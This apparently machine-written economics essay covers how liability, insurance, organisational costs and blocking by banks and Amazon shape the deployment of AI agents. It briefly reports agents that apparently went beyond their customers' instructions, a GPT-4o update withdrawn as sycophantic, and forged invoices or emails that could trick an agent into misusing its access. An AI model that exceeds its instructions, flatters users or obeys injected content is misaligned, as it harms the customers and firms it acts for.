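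A bank can also stop an agent that it neither built nor chose. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, *Fortune*, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase blocks outside agents that try to enter accounts with customers' login details, and that its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called them "too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". The bank has also warned that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any losses, according to *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026). If that position holds up, fear of having to compensate customers can't fully explain the ban, but fraud, security and loss of trust would still give the bank reasons for it.

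Elsewhere, concern about mistakes has limited what agents are allowed to do but hasn't prevented their deployment. The German bank Scalable Capital lets AI assistants prepare trades, but the customer has to approve each one, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money.

### Firms that cannot pay

Some parties could never pay for the harm they might cause. A bookkeeping firm, for example, may have very little money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand. That is enough to pay for almost any error by a payments agent, though perhaps not for a catastrophe.

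The threat of a lawsuit does not fully deter a party that can't pay for all the harm it causes. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If a firm with $1 million in assets runs an agent that could cause $100 million of harm, the firm can lose only $1 million, so it takes only that amount into account when weighing the risk.

If the chance of the accident is 1 per cent a year, the expected harm is 1 million dollars a year, but the firm expects to pay only 10,000. A precaution that costs 200,000 dollars and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by 500,000 a year. Under strict liability it would save the firm only 5,000, so the firm would not buy it.

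The assets a firm needs before liability gives it enough reason to be careful depend on the legal rule. Under strict liability, the precaution cuts the chance of having to pay from 1 to 0.5 per cent, which is worth 200,000 dollars only to a firm with at least 40 million in assets. Under negligence, a firm that takes the required precaution owes nothing even if the accident happens, so its chance of having to pay falls from 1 per cent to zero. That is worth 200,000 dollars to a firm with 20 million. The firm with 1 million would not have enough financial reason to take the precaution under either rule.

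Liability therefore does not stop such a firm from deploying an agent. It could even give the firm an advantage over richer and more careful competitors that expect to pay in full. Legally requiring firms to hold insurance could correct this, but only if insurers were willing to sell it.

### What liability did to earlier products

Studies of older products suggest that liability can encourage or discourage innovation. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore, 1993) compared American manufacturers with different liability costs. Low to moderate costs were associated with more research spending and more new products, and very high costs with less of both. At the average level of liability, research spending as a share of sales was about 15 per cent higher than it would have been without liability.

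The effect was stronger for product research than for research on manufacturing processes. Viscusi and Moore considered this consistent with firms redesigning products because courts had begun to hold them responsible for unsafe designs. They did not measure whether the new designs caused fewer accidents. The light aircraft industry, where liability costs rose steeply while sales collapsed, may be at the harmful end of the range.

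*Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, found a similar effect among the buyers of a technology. After some American states limited what patients could win from doctors and hospitals, inventors patented fewer medical devices, and the drop was largest in the fields where patients sued most often. A likely reason is that doctors who expect lawsuits pay for devices that reduce the risk of mistakes. A bookkeeper who has to repay clients might likewise pay more for an agent that recognises forged emails, which would give builders a reason to develop one.

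Their later paper, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), is less encouraging. Around 1990, Vitek went bankrupt after its jaw implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, a much richer company that had supplied a small amount of the material in each implant. DuPont won most of the cases, but defending them cost far more than it had earned from the sales, and several large suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. Patenting of implants fell by about a third compared with other medical devices.

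A model developer that sells cheap access to a small company building a risky agent is in a position similar to DuPont's. If the agent injures people and the builder goes bankrupt, the victims may sue the developer. The developer could respond by forbidding medical or other dangerous uses, which would also stop careful builders from serving those markets. The comparison is imperfect because a developer can monitor and update its model after selling access, while DuPont had little control over an implant once it was in a patient. These studies also measured research and patents, not how widely people used the products.

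### The amount and the uncertainty

DuPont's case also suggests that a company may withdraw even if it ends up owing very little. Uncertainty about how much a firm will owe can affect deployment differently from the amount itself.

Suppose an agent costs $40,000 to set up and then earns $60,000 a year for five years. An owner who knows that liability will cost $50,000 a year will deploy the agent at once and make $10,000 over the five years. If liability cost $60,000 a year, the owner would never deploy it, even if that cost were predictable.

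Now suppose the cost will be either nothing or 100,000 dollars a year, with equal odds, and that a court will settle the question in a year. The average cost is still 50,000 dollars a year. If the owner starts now and stops after a bad ruling, it makes 90,000 dollars on average, assuming the ruling also covers the first year's errors. If it waits and starts only after a good ruling, it makes 100,000 dollars on average. So it waits, even though it would have started immediately if the cost were known to be 50,000 dollars a year.

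The incentive to wait depends on the set-up cost. If set-up costs less than 20,000 dollars, the owner in this example does better to start at once and stop if the ruling goes against it. Legal uncertainty should therefore delay an agent that needs months of work on old computer systems more than one that a firm can switch on and off cheaply.

Uncertainty can also lead a firm to use an agent but check it too much. If the bookkeeper doesn't know how much care a court would require, it may telephone suppliers even about accounts they have used for years, spending 10 dollars to prevent an expected loss of 50 cents. A court ruling or a clear contract could end those calls without reducing what the bookkeeper owes when it is careless. It would not make an agent worth using if the agent's errors cost more than it saves.

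## Whether agents can be insured

A firm too small to pay for the harm its agent might cause could buy insurance, if an insurer would sell it. The firm would then pay a small premium each year instead of risking a large but unlikely loss. If a bookkeeping firm has a 1 per cent chance each year of an agent error that costs $1 million, its average loss is $10,000 a year, and an insurer can take on the risk for somewhat more than that.

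Insurers can profitably cover only some risks. They need many customers whose losses are mostly independent of each other, so that the yearly total is predictable. They have to estimate how often losses happen and how much they cost, and be able to survive a very bad year. They also need to tell careful customers from careless ones, or they will charge both the wrong price.

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites an assessment of generative AI against the Berliner framework, a nine-part test that insurers have used for more than four decades. Generative AI failed the criteria for the largest possible loss, loss frequency, and how much less the insurer knows than the customer. It had difficulty meeting most of the others. The assessment covers generative AI as a whole, though an agent that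 edits a test copy of a website is much easier to insure than one that moves money.

### When one fault hits everyone

Suppose an insurer covers a thousand firms, each with the bookkeeper's 1 per cent chance of a $1 million loss. Claims average $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total typically varies by about $3 million either way. If all the firms use the same model, and one fault would make every agent fail at once, claims still average $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other.

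An insurer must hold enough capital to pay its claims in a bad year, and European rules require enough to cover a loss expected once in 200 years. The table shows how this requirement affects the price of insurance if investors want a return of 10 per cent a year on the capital they put at risk. It leaves out the insurer's running costs. In the middle row, three model providers each serve about 267 of the firms, and each provider has a 1 per cent chance of a fault that hits all its customers.

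| How the agents fail | Average claims a year | Claims in a 1-in-200 year | Premium per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | $10 million | $19 million | $10,900 |
| In three large groups, with 200 firms independent | $10 million | About $270 million | About $36,000 |
| All together | $10 million | $1 billion | $109,000 |

Few firms would buy the policy at $109,000 a year, because the premiums would add up to the full $1 million in just over nine years, while the firm expects a loss of that size only once a century.

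Selling more policies does not solve the problem. With independent losses, going from 1,000 firms to 100,000 cuts the typical variation in the average claim from about $3,100 per firm to about $310. A shared cause puts a floor under that variation, as Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) show in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*. Let q be the chance of a shared failure in a given year, S the average claim per firm when it happens, and I the average claim when it doesn't. As the number of firms grows, the standard deviation of the average claim approaches

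√(q(1 − q)) × |S − I|.

If a shared failure has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening but would cost every firm $1 million, and claims otherwise average $10,000, the floor is about $31,000 per firm, nearly three times the average claim.

Real agents probably fall between the extremes. Trout and colleagues report that three providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for over 80 per cent of deployments. That figure covers the market for business access to models, so the share for agents could differ. Some faults have already reached many customers at once. Researchers found a weakness in Salesforce's agent product that affected every agent built on it and could have leaked customer data. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then withdrew the change a week later because many users found it sycophantic.

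Failures may also be less correlated than the market shares suggest. Each provider sells several models that fail in different ways, and most companies that build applications keep a backup with another provider. Attacks that could spread across all providers' agents have so far appeared only in demonstrations. However, a backup helps more with an outage than with a bad decision, because switching models does not recover money an agent has already sent.

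Changing provider would not protect firms from a legal shock either, since one appeal ruling could make thousands of them liable for something they had all been doing. Trout and colleagues note that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

Insurers deal with shared failures mainly by capping payouts and excluding losses that start in the underlying model. The exclusion removes much of the coverage a customer wants, because an agent's false statement or wrong decision may well come from the model. It is also hard to apply, because a claims adjuster has to find out whether the model or the firm's own set-up caused the error. That might require rerunning the instructions on the bare model and comparing the results with detailed logs, which many firms may not have kept.

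The two sides can also disagree about whether a loss came from one event or many. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent loses $20 million to 400 similar forged emails, under a policy that pays up to $1 million per event. The insurer owes $1 million if the emails count as one event, but the full $20 million if they count as 400, unless the policy has a lower annual cap. Billions of dollars depended on the same question after the attacks on the World Trade Center, when a court had to decide whether the two plane crashes were one event or two.

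### Few losses to learn from

Records of past claims are of little help in pricing insurance for agents. In *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (October 2026), Sellers notes that businesses that deploy AI barely appear in a study by the research organisation RAND of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Hinton reports in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (2026) that 84 per cent of the incidents involved misinformation or deepfakes, and 60 per cent of the lawsuits concerned intellectual property or the way developers had trained their models. An insurer cannot use these cases to estimate how often a bookkeeper's agent will pay the wrong account. Public databases also rarely record what an incident cost.

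Insurers' own claims data do not show how much loss AI has caused. Businesses rank AI as their second biggest risk in Allianz's annual survey, but AI is not among the top 20 causes in its claims data, according to Hinton's *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (2026). Allianz says many AI losses are recorded under other labels, such as cyber or product liability, and the head of its AI claims centre calls the confirmed ones "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but the data are also consistent with AI having caused few losses so far.

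Trout and colleagues also compared the growth of incidents with the growth of use. Between 2023 and 2025, their index of incidents roughly doubled each year, while their index of use multiplied by about 4.5 each year. Over the two years, incidents rose about fourfold and use about twentyfold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent.

This is weak evidence about agents, because the incident index combines press reports with OpenAI's counts of legal notices, moderated content and material it reported to a child-protection body. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy, and the period they cover too short, for strong conclusions. Even with the fall in the rate, an insurer that based its premiums on a customer's staff numbers could face four times the claims with no extra income, so Trout and colleagues recommend charging by how much AI the customer uses.

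Trout and colleagues also find that the worst cases are becoming more severe. In 2022 the typical example was Air Canada's chatbot, which gave mistaken advice about refunds. In 2025 Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, was suing Google over false statements in AI search results, which it blamed for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. They expect that some of the wrongful-death suits against AI companies could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each.

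These are mostly claims and forecasts, and courts may award much less. The worst case also tends to be worse in a larger sample, so twenty times as much use would probably have produced bigger disasters even if each use were no more dangerous. An insurer needs extra capital to cover bigger disasters, whether they come from more use or from more dangerous use.

Scarce data need not make a risk uninsurable. In the early years of commercial nuclear power, insurers estimated that a reactor would have a serious incident about once in 400 years of operation. A later study found this was roughly right, while a government estimate of once in 20,000 years greatly understated the risk. The insurers employed engineers who inspected each site. But an inspection of an agent goes out of date much sooner, because a firm may change the agent's model twice in a year, while a reactor stays much the same for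 decades.

### Telling careful firms from careless ones

Suppose half of the thousand firms check new bank details and expect to lose $4,000 each a year, while the other half check nothing and expect to lose $16,000. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges everyone the average, $10,000. If the careful firms will pay no more than $6,000, they leave. The insurer then collects $5 million from the careless firms and pays them $8 million, so it has to raise the premium to at least $16,000. This is adverse selection, and it leaves the careful half without insurance even though an insurer could have covered them profitably for $5,000 each.

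An inspection costing less than $2,000 per firm would solve the problem, because careful firms could prove they are careful and still pay less than $6,000 in total. Insurers do not yet seem to know their customers that well. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of the underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The underwriters' customers may be better than average, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

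One way to inspect an agent is to certify it against a standard. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company introduced a standard called AIUC-1 in 2025 and revises it every quarter. It requires specific technical measures, such as filters that check an agent's answers against its sources. An agent must also reach set scores in outside tests to get and keep its certificate. Other standards are less strict. The US government's voluntary framework only recommends measures against invented answers, and the international management standard ISO 42001 does not mention them.

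Trout, the lead author, and two of the co-authors work for the company that owns AIUC-1, which sells both the standard and AI insurance. The paper discloses this and compares four standards on the same set of features. It makes a reasonable case that AIUC-1 is more detailed, but it has no claims data to show that certified agents cause smaller losses. Quarterly tests are also unlikely to include the tens of thousands of trials needed to rule out a rare, expensive error.

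Xu and colleagues propose pricing agents from their execution records, logs of each action an agent takes. Their software sorts the actions into types, such as reading a file or making a payment, and scores each on how far the damage could spread, how uncertain it is, when it comes in the task and how clearly a loss could be traced to it. It then multiplies the result by a score for how hard the action is to undo, so reading a file adds nothing to the risk. Finally, it estimates the expected claim from the record, the value of the customer's assets and the terms of the policy.

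Among simulated customers, risk-based pricing cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per task. Under a flat price, low-risk customers had overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms had underpaid by up to $55,000. These gains are overstated because the researchers' own rules generated the simulated losses. On 5,000 real coding runs, the risk score was only moderately good at separating dangerous runs from safe ones. It scored 0.64 on an accuracy measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1.

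When the researchers used the records of 1,000 real coding runs to decide which actions needed review, the average of the worst 5 per cent of estimated losses fell by 72 per cent. Accurate premiums alone would only have moved those losses from the customer to the insurer.

Their method works only for an agent with a defined role and limited permissions. An insurer cannot usefully compare the records of an agent that may do anything. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) likewise treats the authority an owner delegates to an agent as central to the risk. A firm may therefore have to narrow its agent's job, or require a person to approve some steps, to get cover at an acceptable price.

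### What policies cover now

Many firms that run agents already have some insurance for them, often without having asked for it. If a bookkeeper's professional liability policy covers mistakes in its services and does not mention AI, it may well cover an agent's mistakes too. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate from March 2026 that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to agents comes from this kind of unstated coverage, known as silent coverage. Insurers haven't charged for it and can't tell how much of it they have.

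Customers can't rely on this cover either, because whether a claim succeeds depends on wording written before anyone thought about agents. Insurers have also started to remove the cover. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, began offering insurers optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The exclusions apply to bodily injury, property damage, and what insurers call personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation.

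The spread of these exclusions is easy to overestimate. More than 80 per cent of American property and casualty policies use the office's forms, but RAND had no data on how many insurers had adopted these exclusions. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of such requests by April. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not require it to. A lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) has seen more insurers seek permission to use the standard forms.

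The wording of the exclusions matters as much as their number. The standard exclusions would change little for the bookkeeper, because a general liability policy usually wouldn't pay for a client's purely financial loss anyway. Berkley's much broader exclusion removes cover for losses connected with almost any use of AI, and for claims about staff training or what a company has told investors about its AI. The law firm Fenwick warns that narrower definitions in the basic policy can also reduce cover, even without an obvious AI exclusion.

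A few insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI. Munich Re covers errors, bias and poor performance by AI systems. Coalition added AI-related security failures and fraudulent payment instructions, including deepfakes, to its cyber policies. This might help with a forged email but not with an agent's ordinary mistakes. Newer companies such as Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company sell separate AI policies. These pay at most $50 million, and Trout and colleagues describe the products as expensive, scarce and often narrow.

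A firm may need several policies to cover one agent. The insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM describe four incidents that they say would each involve different policies: a deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, a faulty output that harms someone else and an outage at an AI provider. Hinton notes in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (2026) that they do not specify which policy would pay in each case.

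### Electricity, reactors, terrorism and hacking

In 1894, insurers worried about fires from electrical equipment founded Underwriters Laboratories to test it. Insurers and shops came to look for its mark, and building codes later required certified equipment for some purposes. AIUC-1 follows this model, but the process was slow, and AI developers can replace a model within months. In 1995, Underwriters Laboratories investigated a device that cuts the power when wiring sparks. It published a standard in 1996, and the American electrical code required the device from 1999.

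Nuclear power needed more than a standard, because no insurer could pay for a severe accident. American electricity companies would not build reactors until the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited their liability. Under today's version, private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the reactor owners together cover about the next $13 billion, and the government deals with anything beyond that. CSIS and Trout et al. both suggest a similar arrangement for AI catastrophes.

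The scheme would suit the developers of the strongest models, because there are few of them and they could inspect one another, as reactor owners do. It would help a bookkeeper much less, because a bookkeeper's losses are small enough for ordinary insurance. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer almost no cover for AI disasters that cost more than $50 billion.

Before the attacks of September 2001, insurers covered terrorism in ordinary policies without charging for it, much as they now cover agents. They suddenly excluded it afterwards. Banks required insurance for their loans, so major building projects stopped, and airlines could not fly until governments stepped in. The United States then created a public backstop for terrorism insurance, which brought private insurers back. There is some evidence that the subsidy also made them or their customers less careful.

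Poor cyber insurance, however, did not prevent mass adoption of the internet by businesses, though it may have slowed some of them. CSIS estimates that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and its coverage is still limited. Among businesses that have it, insurance pays for only 28 per cent of the losses in an average breach, and estimates for the whole economy range from 1 to 10 per cent of cyber losses.

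The difference is probably due to lenders, who had written insurance into their contracts before 2001, so a building project without it broke the terms of its loan. Far fewer contracts would have required cyber insurance when companies were first going online. Another reason is that insurers withdrew from terrorism cover within months, while the cyber market grew slowly from almost nothing.

### Does missing insurance stop deployment?

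CSIS argues that for many businesses, perhaps most, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. It cites the 2012 American and European sanctions that denied liability insurance to tankers carrying Iranian oil. Most large oil ports would not admit uninsured ships, and Iran's oil exports fell steeply. Insurance was not the only cause, because the European Union had also stopped buying the oil, but the example shows how a lack of insurance can stop an activity when someone else requires proof of cover.

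That has not happened for most agents. CSIS itself accepts that most current business policies probably cover AI. The share of American businesses using AI rose between May and October 2026, after the standard exclusions became available. This is weak evidence, because the figure includes chatbots and an exclusion normally takes effect when a policy is renewed.

Large companies can also bear losses themselves. A company with a thousand offices, each facing the bookkeeper's risk, can pool that risk and budget about $10 million a year for losses, as long as the offices do not all fail together. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have kept releasing models with far less insurance than they might need. According to CSIS, OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds.

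Demand for AI insurance looks weaker when firms have to pay for it. In the survey that found over 90 per cent of business leaders wanted AI cover, more than two thirds would pay at least 10 per cent extra for it. For a firm that pays $5,000 in premiums, 10 per cent is $500, far below the $10,000 average loss in the bookkeeper's case. Many respondents also admitted their firms did not understand the risks well, according to The Actuary Magazine's *Insights*. Snape's *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance* (2026) reports that Neil Kessler, chief executive of the insurance broker CRC Specialty, thinks it may take real losses to persuade businesses to buy. If firms are using AI and declining cover, a lack of insurance is not stopping them from deploying it.

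Even an estimate from a company that sells AI insurance implies a modest effect. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company calculates that good insurance could be worth about $200 billion to the American economy after ten years. It started with a forecast of about $2 trillion in benefits from AI and scaled it up or down using a score for how prepared the country is. The company chose how much the score would change, so the result mostly reflects that assumption. If the estimate is right, AI would still deliver more than 90 per cent of the benefit in the pessimistic case.

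Smaller firms are more exposed. A $1 million loss that a large company would barely notice could close the bookkeeping firm. The firm needs an affordable policy that covers its agent's mistakes. The $50 million limit on AI policies would be high enough, since even 400 frauds would cost it $20 million. Until the firm finds such a policy, a cautious owner may still have a clerk approve every payment. An owner who hasn't read the new exclusion will carry on as before, and clients may discover after a fraud that neither the firm nor its insurer will pay.

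Contracts could have a stronger effect than an owner's caution. Business customers routinely refuse suppliers that cannot prove they have the right insurance. If a hospital requires $10 million of liability cover that includes AI, a small company may be unable to sell it an agent, even if the agent works well. A large supplier could buy the cover more easily or persuade the hospital to accept the supplier's own guarantee instead. Nobody appears to have counted how many contracts require cover that includes AI, so the size of this barrier is unknown.

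A law could make the requirement general. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI, as most American states require for cars. This would help compensate people harmed by firms that could not otherwise pay. It would also legally bar agents that no insurer would cover from those uses, regardless of the size of their owners.

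## The cost of fitting agents into organisations

A firm that has found affordable insurance for an agent still has to get it working with the firm's staff, records and software. The firm pays for much of this work before the agent handles its first case.

### What the firm has to pay for

Suppose a manufacturer wants an agent to process invoices from its suppliers. A clerk now opens each invoice, finds the matching order, confirms that the goods arrived and approves the payment. The agent needs the same records, but the orders may be in one system and the delivery notes in another that dates from the 1990s and can't exchange data with newer software. Some agreed prices may exist only in old emails. Someone has to connect these sources before the agent can do the clerk's work.

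Then the firm has to decide what the agent can access. The clerk's login probably gives access to far more than the job requires. That is a bigger risk with an agent, because a forged invoice might trick it into misusing that access thousands of times before anyone notices. The security team has to set up an account with fewer permissions, record what the agent does and make sure someone can shut the agent off.

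The clerk also knows things that nobody has written down. One supplier always bills for a full pallet and refunds the difference later, and staff at one warehouse often forget to record deliveries. An agent without this knowledge would report the first as an overcharge and the second as missing goods. The firm can ask the clerk to explain such habits in advance, or correct the agent's mistakes as they happen.

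Even an agent that knows all this may not speed up payments if managers still approve them at a weekly meeting. The firm has to redesign the work by changing who approves what and finding something else for the clerk to do. It also has to test the agent before launch and keep checking its output for as long as the checks cost less than the errors they prevent.

Finally, deploying an agent requires other people's cooperation. A clerk who expects to lose the job has little reason to explain how the work is done. In Germany, works councils elected by employees have a legal say over technology that can monitor staff, which might include an agent that logs each clerk's approvals. A profession can also resist, as anaesthetists did with the Sedasys sedation machine, and a bank can refuse to deal with the agent.

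### Why large users move first

If set-up costs $500,000 and the agent saves $5 an invoice, the firm breaks even after 100,000 invoices. A company that receives a million invoices a year does so in about five weeks. One that receives 10,000 a year needs ten years, and will probably have replaced its accounting software by then.

Maintenance makes the difference larger. If maintaining the agent costs $100,000 a year, the large company is barely affected, but the small one, which saves only $50,000 a year, never recovers its investment. It would need to process 20,000 invoices a year just to pay for the maintenance.

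Firms can easily leave upkeep out of the budget. For *Why insurance AI pilots stall after deployment*, Green (2026) interviewed Rob Galbraith, a former head of innovation in the insurance industry, who describes insurers that pay for a project, launch the model and then close the project. The data scientists move to other work, the business experts return to their usual jobs, and nobody is left to monitor or update the model. Green also cites a 2025 finding by the consultancy BCG that only 7 per cent of insurers had brought AI systems to scale. Galbraith's account is one plausible reason for such a low figure, but the figure doesn't show why the other insurers hadn't done so.

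High fixed costs would help explain why large American firms use AI about twice as often as small ones, though large firms also employ more specialists and have more kinds of work to try it on.

Small firms can share the cost by buying an agent from their software supplier. If 50 companies, each with 10,000 invoices, use the same accounting program, its supplier can spend the $500,000 once and recover it by charging each company $10,000. But the supplier can't learn every customer's unwritten habits or change how every customer approves invoices, so the shared agent will probably handle the standard invoices and leave the unusual ones to the clerk.

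### Twelve companies that build software

Companies have trouble moving agents from experiments into daily work even in software engineering, where the use of agents is most advanced. Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies for *Agentic AI in Industry*. They placed each company on a six-level scale by the most advanced use of AI that a participant reported in production.

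| Level | What the company uses in production | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing official, though individuals use their own tools | 0 |
| 1 | Assistants that the company provides, with some light use of agents | 7 |
| 2 | Agents that handle specific, limited tasks | 4 |
| 3 | Several agents that divide up work under human direction | 1 |
| 4 | Agents that build complete software from a general description | 0 |
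| 5 | Agents that monitor, repair and rebuild software by themselves | 0 |

Four of the companies had experiments that went beyond what they used in production. One, which works under safety regulation, had built a group of agents that break down possible malfunctions, rate their severity and draw up a table of safety requirements. It could not use them in its regular safety work, which requires documented limits on how a tool behaves. Nobody could provide these limits because the agents' output varies from run to run.

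The interviews point to four recurring barriers between an experiment and production:

- Context: the information an agent needs is scattered across code, requirements, design documents and regulations, and there is often more of it than the model can take in at once.
- Proprietary content: models do poorly with a company's own programming languages, definitions and hardware tools, which hardly appear in their training data.
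- Variable output: tests catch some faults in what an agent produces, but they can't establish that it does what the company intended.
- Confidentiality: some data can't leave the company's premises, so the company has to run a smaller and less capable model there.

Solving one of these problems can make another worse. One company ran models on its own machines to keep its data private, but those models were weaker than the large cloud models and expensive to adapt to its in-house languages. It also built a searchable database of internal documents for the agents, which it had to keep updating as the code changed. The work did help with code review, where agents reportedly cut the time to resolve a bug from days or weeks to hours.

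The four barriers do not include redesigning work or gaining the consent of staff. That may be because the researchers interviewed people about software tools, and engineers are more likely to complain about a model's memory than about how their organisation is structured. The sample is also small, and recruiting through professional networks favoured people who already knew about AI. Companies with less interest in AI would probably rank lower still.

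### Nine steps out of ten

If a job has ten steps of an hour each and an agent does one of them instantly, the job still takes nine hours. No improvement to that agent can save more than the one hour. In general, if a share f of the time goes s times faster, the whole job goes

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

times faster. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. With f at one tenth, the result never exceeds 1.11, however large s becomes. To halve the total time, agents would have to take over five of the ten steps completely.

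Work can also queue for review. Suppose a team writes ten changes to its software a day and can review twelve. If agents raise the number written to 30, the team still finishes only twelve a day. Tripling the number of changes written raises output by just 20 per cent, and the backlog grows by 18 changes a day.

Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found this pressure in their interviews. Every company at level 2 required a person to verify the agents' work, and one required two people for each code review. Participants worried about losing track of their own code as agents produced it faster than anyone could read it. Two said that for complex or unusual tasks it was "faster to write code from scratch" than to check the generated version line by line.

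The arithmetic assumes that the other nine steps stay as they are. The team could move some of its writers to reviewing, and the manufacturer could cancel its weekly approval meeting. Large gains from a new technology often depend on this kind of change, which can take a long time.

### Waiting for new factories

The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known account of such a delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In the late nineteenth century, a typical American factory had one steam engine or water wheel, which turned long iron shafts running through the building. Belts connected the shafts to each machine. Owners had to place machines near the shafts, often on several floors, and the shafts kept turning even when only a few machines were in use.

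Power stations began selling electricity in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. They did not supply half until about 1920. Many of the first buyers replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some energy but did not change how the work was done.

The larger gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order materials moved through them, put them in cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one for repairs without stopping the rest. Most of these benefits required a new building, and few owners would tear down a factory that still made money. David linked the spread of these motors to about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s.

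The high price of electricity, which fell sharply after 1900, also contributed to the delay. Firms can change their approval rules more quickly than they can build factories, so forty years is a poor forecast for AI agents. But a manufacturer that gives an agent the clerk's job and changes nothing else is much like the factory owner who bought a motor and kept the belts.

### The productivity J-curve

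Reorganising costs money before it brings in any. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains how this can make a useful technology look like a failure at first. Suppose 100 employees produce goods worth $10 million a year, and their firm takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign the work around agents. Output falls to $9 million with the same number of staff, so measured productivity drops by 10 per cent. The better way of working that the ten employees have created is valuable, but official statistics mostly don't count it as output.

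If the firm later produces $11 million with the same 100 people, measured productivity rises to 10 per cent above its starting level. This overstates the gain, because part of the rise is a return on the year of redesign, which nobody recorded as an investment. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 would have been about 16 per cent higher if the statistics had included the unrecorded investment that accompanied computers and software.

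There is some direct evidence of a productivity dip after firms adopt AI. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by Kristina McElheran, Brynjolfsson and two colleagues, used Census data on American manufacturers from 2017 and 2021. Firms that adopted AI became less productive at first, and older firms lost the most. Among surviving firms, those that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster than others, but this comparison leaves out some of the firms for which AI worked worst. The data also predate today's agents.

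More recent figures fit several explanations. Many executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had not affected productivity. Their firms could be at the bottom of the J-curve, or AI could have been of little use to them. In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that the upward part of the curve had begun, because American productivity had grown by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, roughly twice its average over the previous decade. But one good year could have many causes. A better test would be whether the firms that spent most on reorganising later gain the most, because without such a test the theory can explain any disappointing result as an early stage of success.

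### When a bank or a shop says no

Money and patience don't help much if an agent has to work through another company's system and that company refuses. JPMorgan Chase blocks outside agents, and *U.S. banks block AI agents in customer accounts* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley, Bank of America and Citi were also restricting them in October 2026. The news site Axios reported that some agents appeared to have gone beyond their customers' instructions. *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately verify this.

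The restrictions were still spreading in late November, when American Express warned customers that an agent signing in with their credentials "may no longer be able to connect", according to Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026). 凤凰网's *美国AI代理购物迎“黑五”大考* (2026), a Chinese account of the Black Friday sales, reports that the company also planned to protect customers from wrong charges by registered agents. Some companies may therefore be moving towards a list of approved agents. That would favour large developers, which have the resources to negotiate with each bank, over small firms that have built their own agents.

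Amazon's dispute with Perplexity has moved from computer-hacking law to contract law. In August, the appeals court lifted the ban on Perplexity's shopping agent, reasoning that the customer, not Perplexity, was entering Amazon's computers. The agent takes screenshots on the customer's own machine and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click but never contact Amazon's servers. The law firm Cooley, in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), points out that the result could differ for an agent that acts more independently or connects to a website directly. The court also left Amazon free to sue for breach of its terms of service.

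The August ruling made it harder for Amazon to use hacking law against agents but did not require Amazon to serve them, so Amazon soon changed course. On the evening of 20 September, it began blocking Muse, an assistant made by Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. The next day, it filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). In early December, Amazon was still blocking other companies' shopping agents, while Walmart allowed approved ones within limits set by the customer, according to International Business Times' *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (2026).

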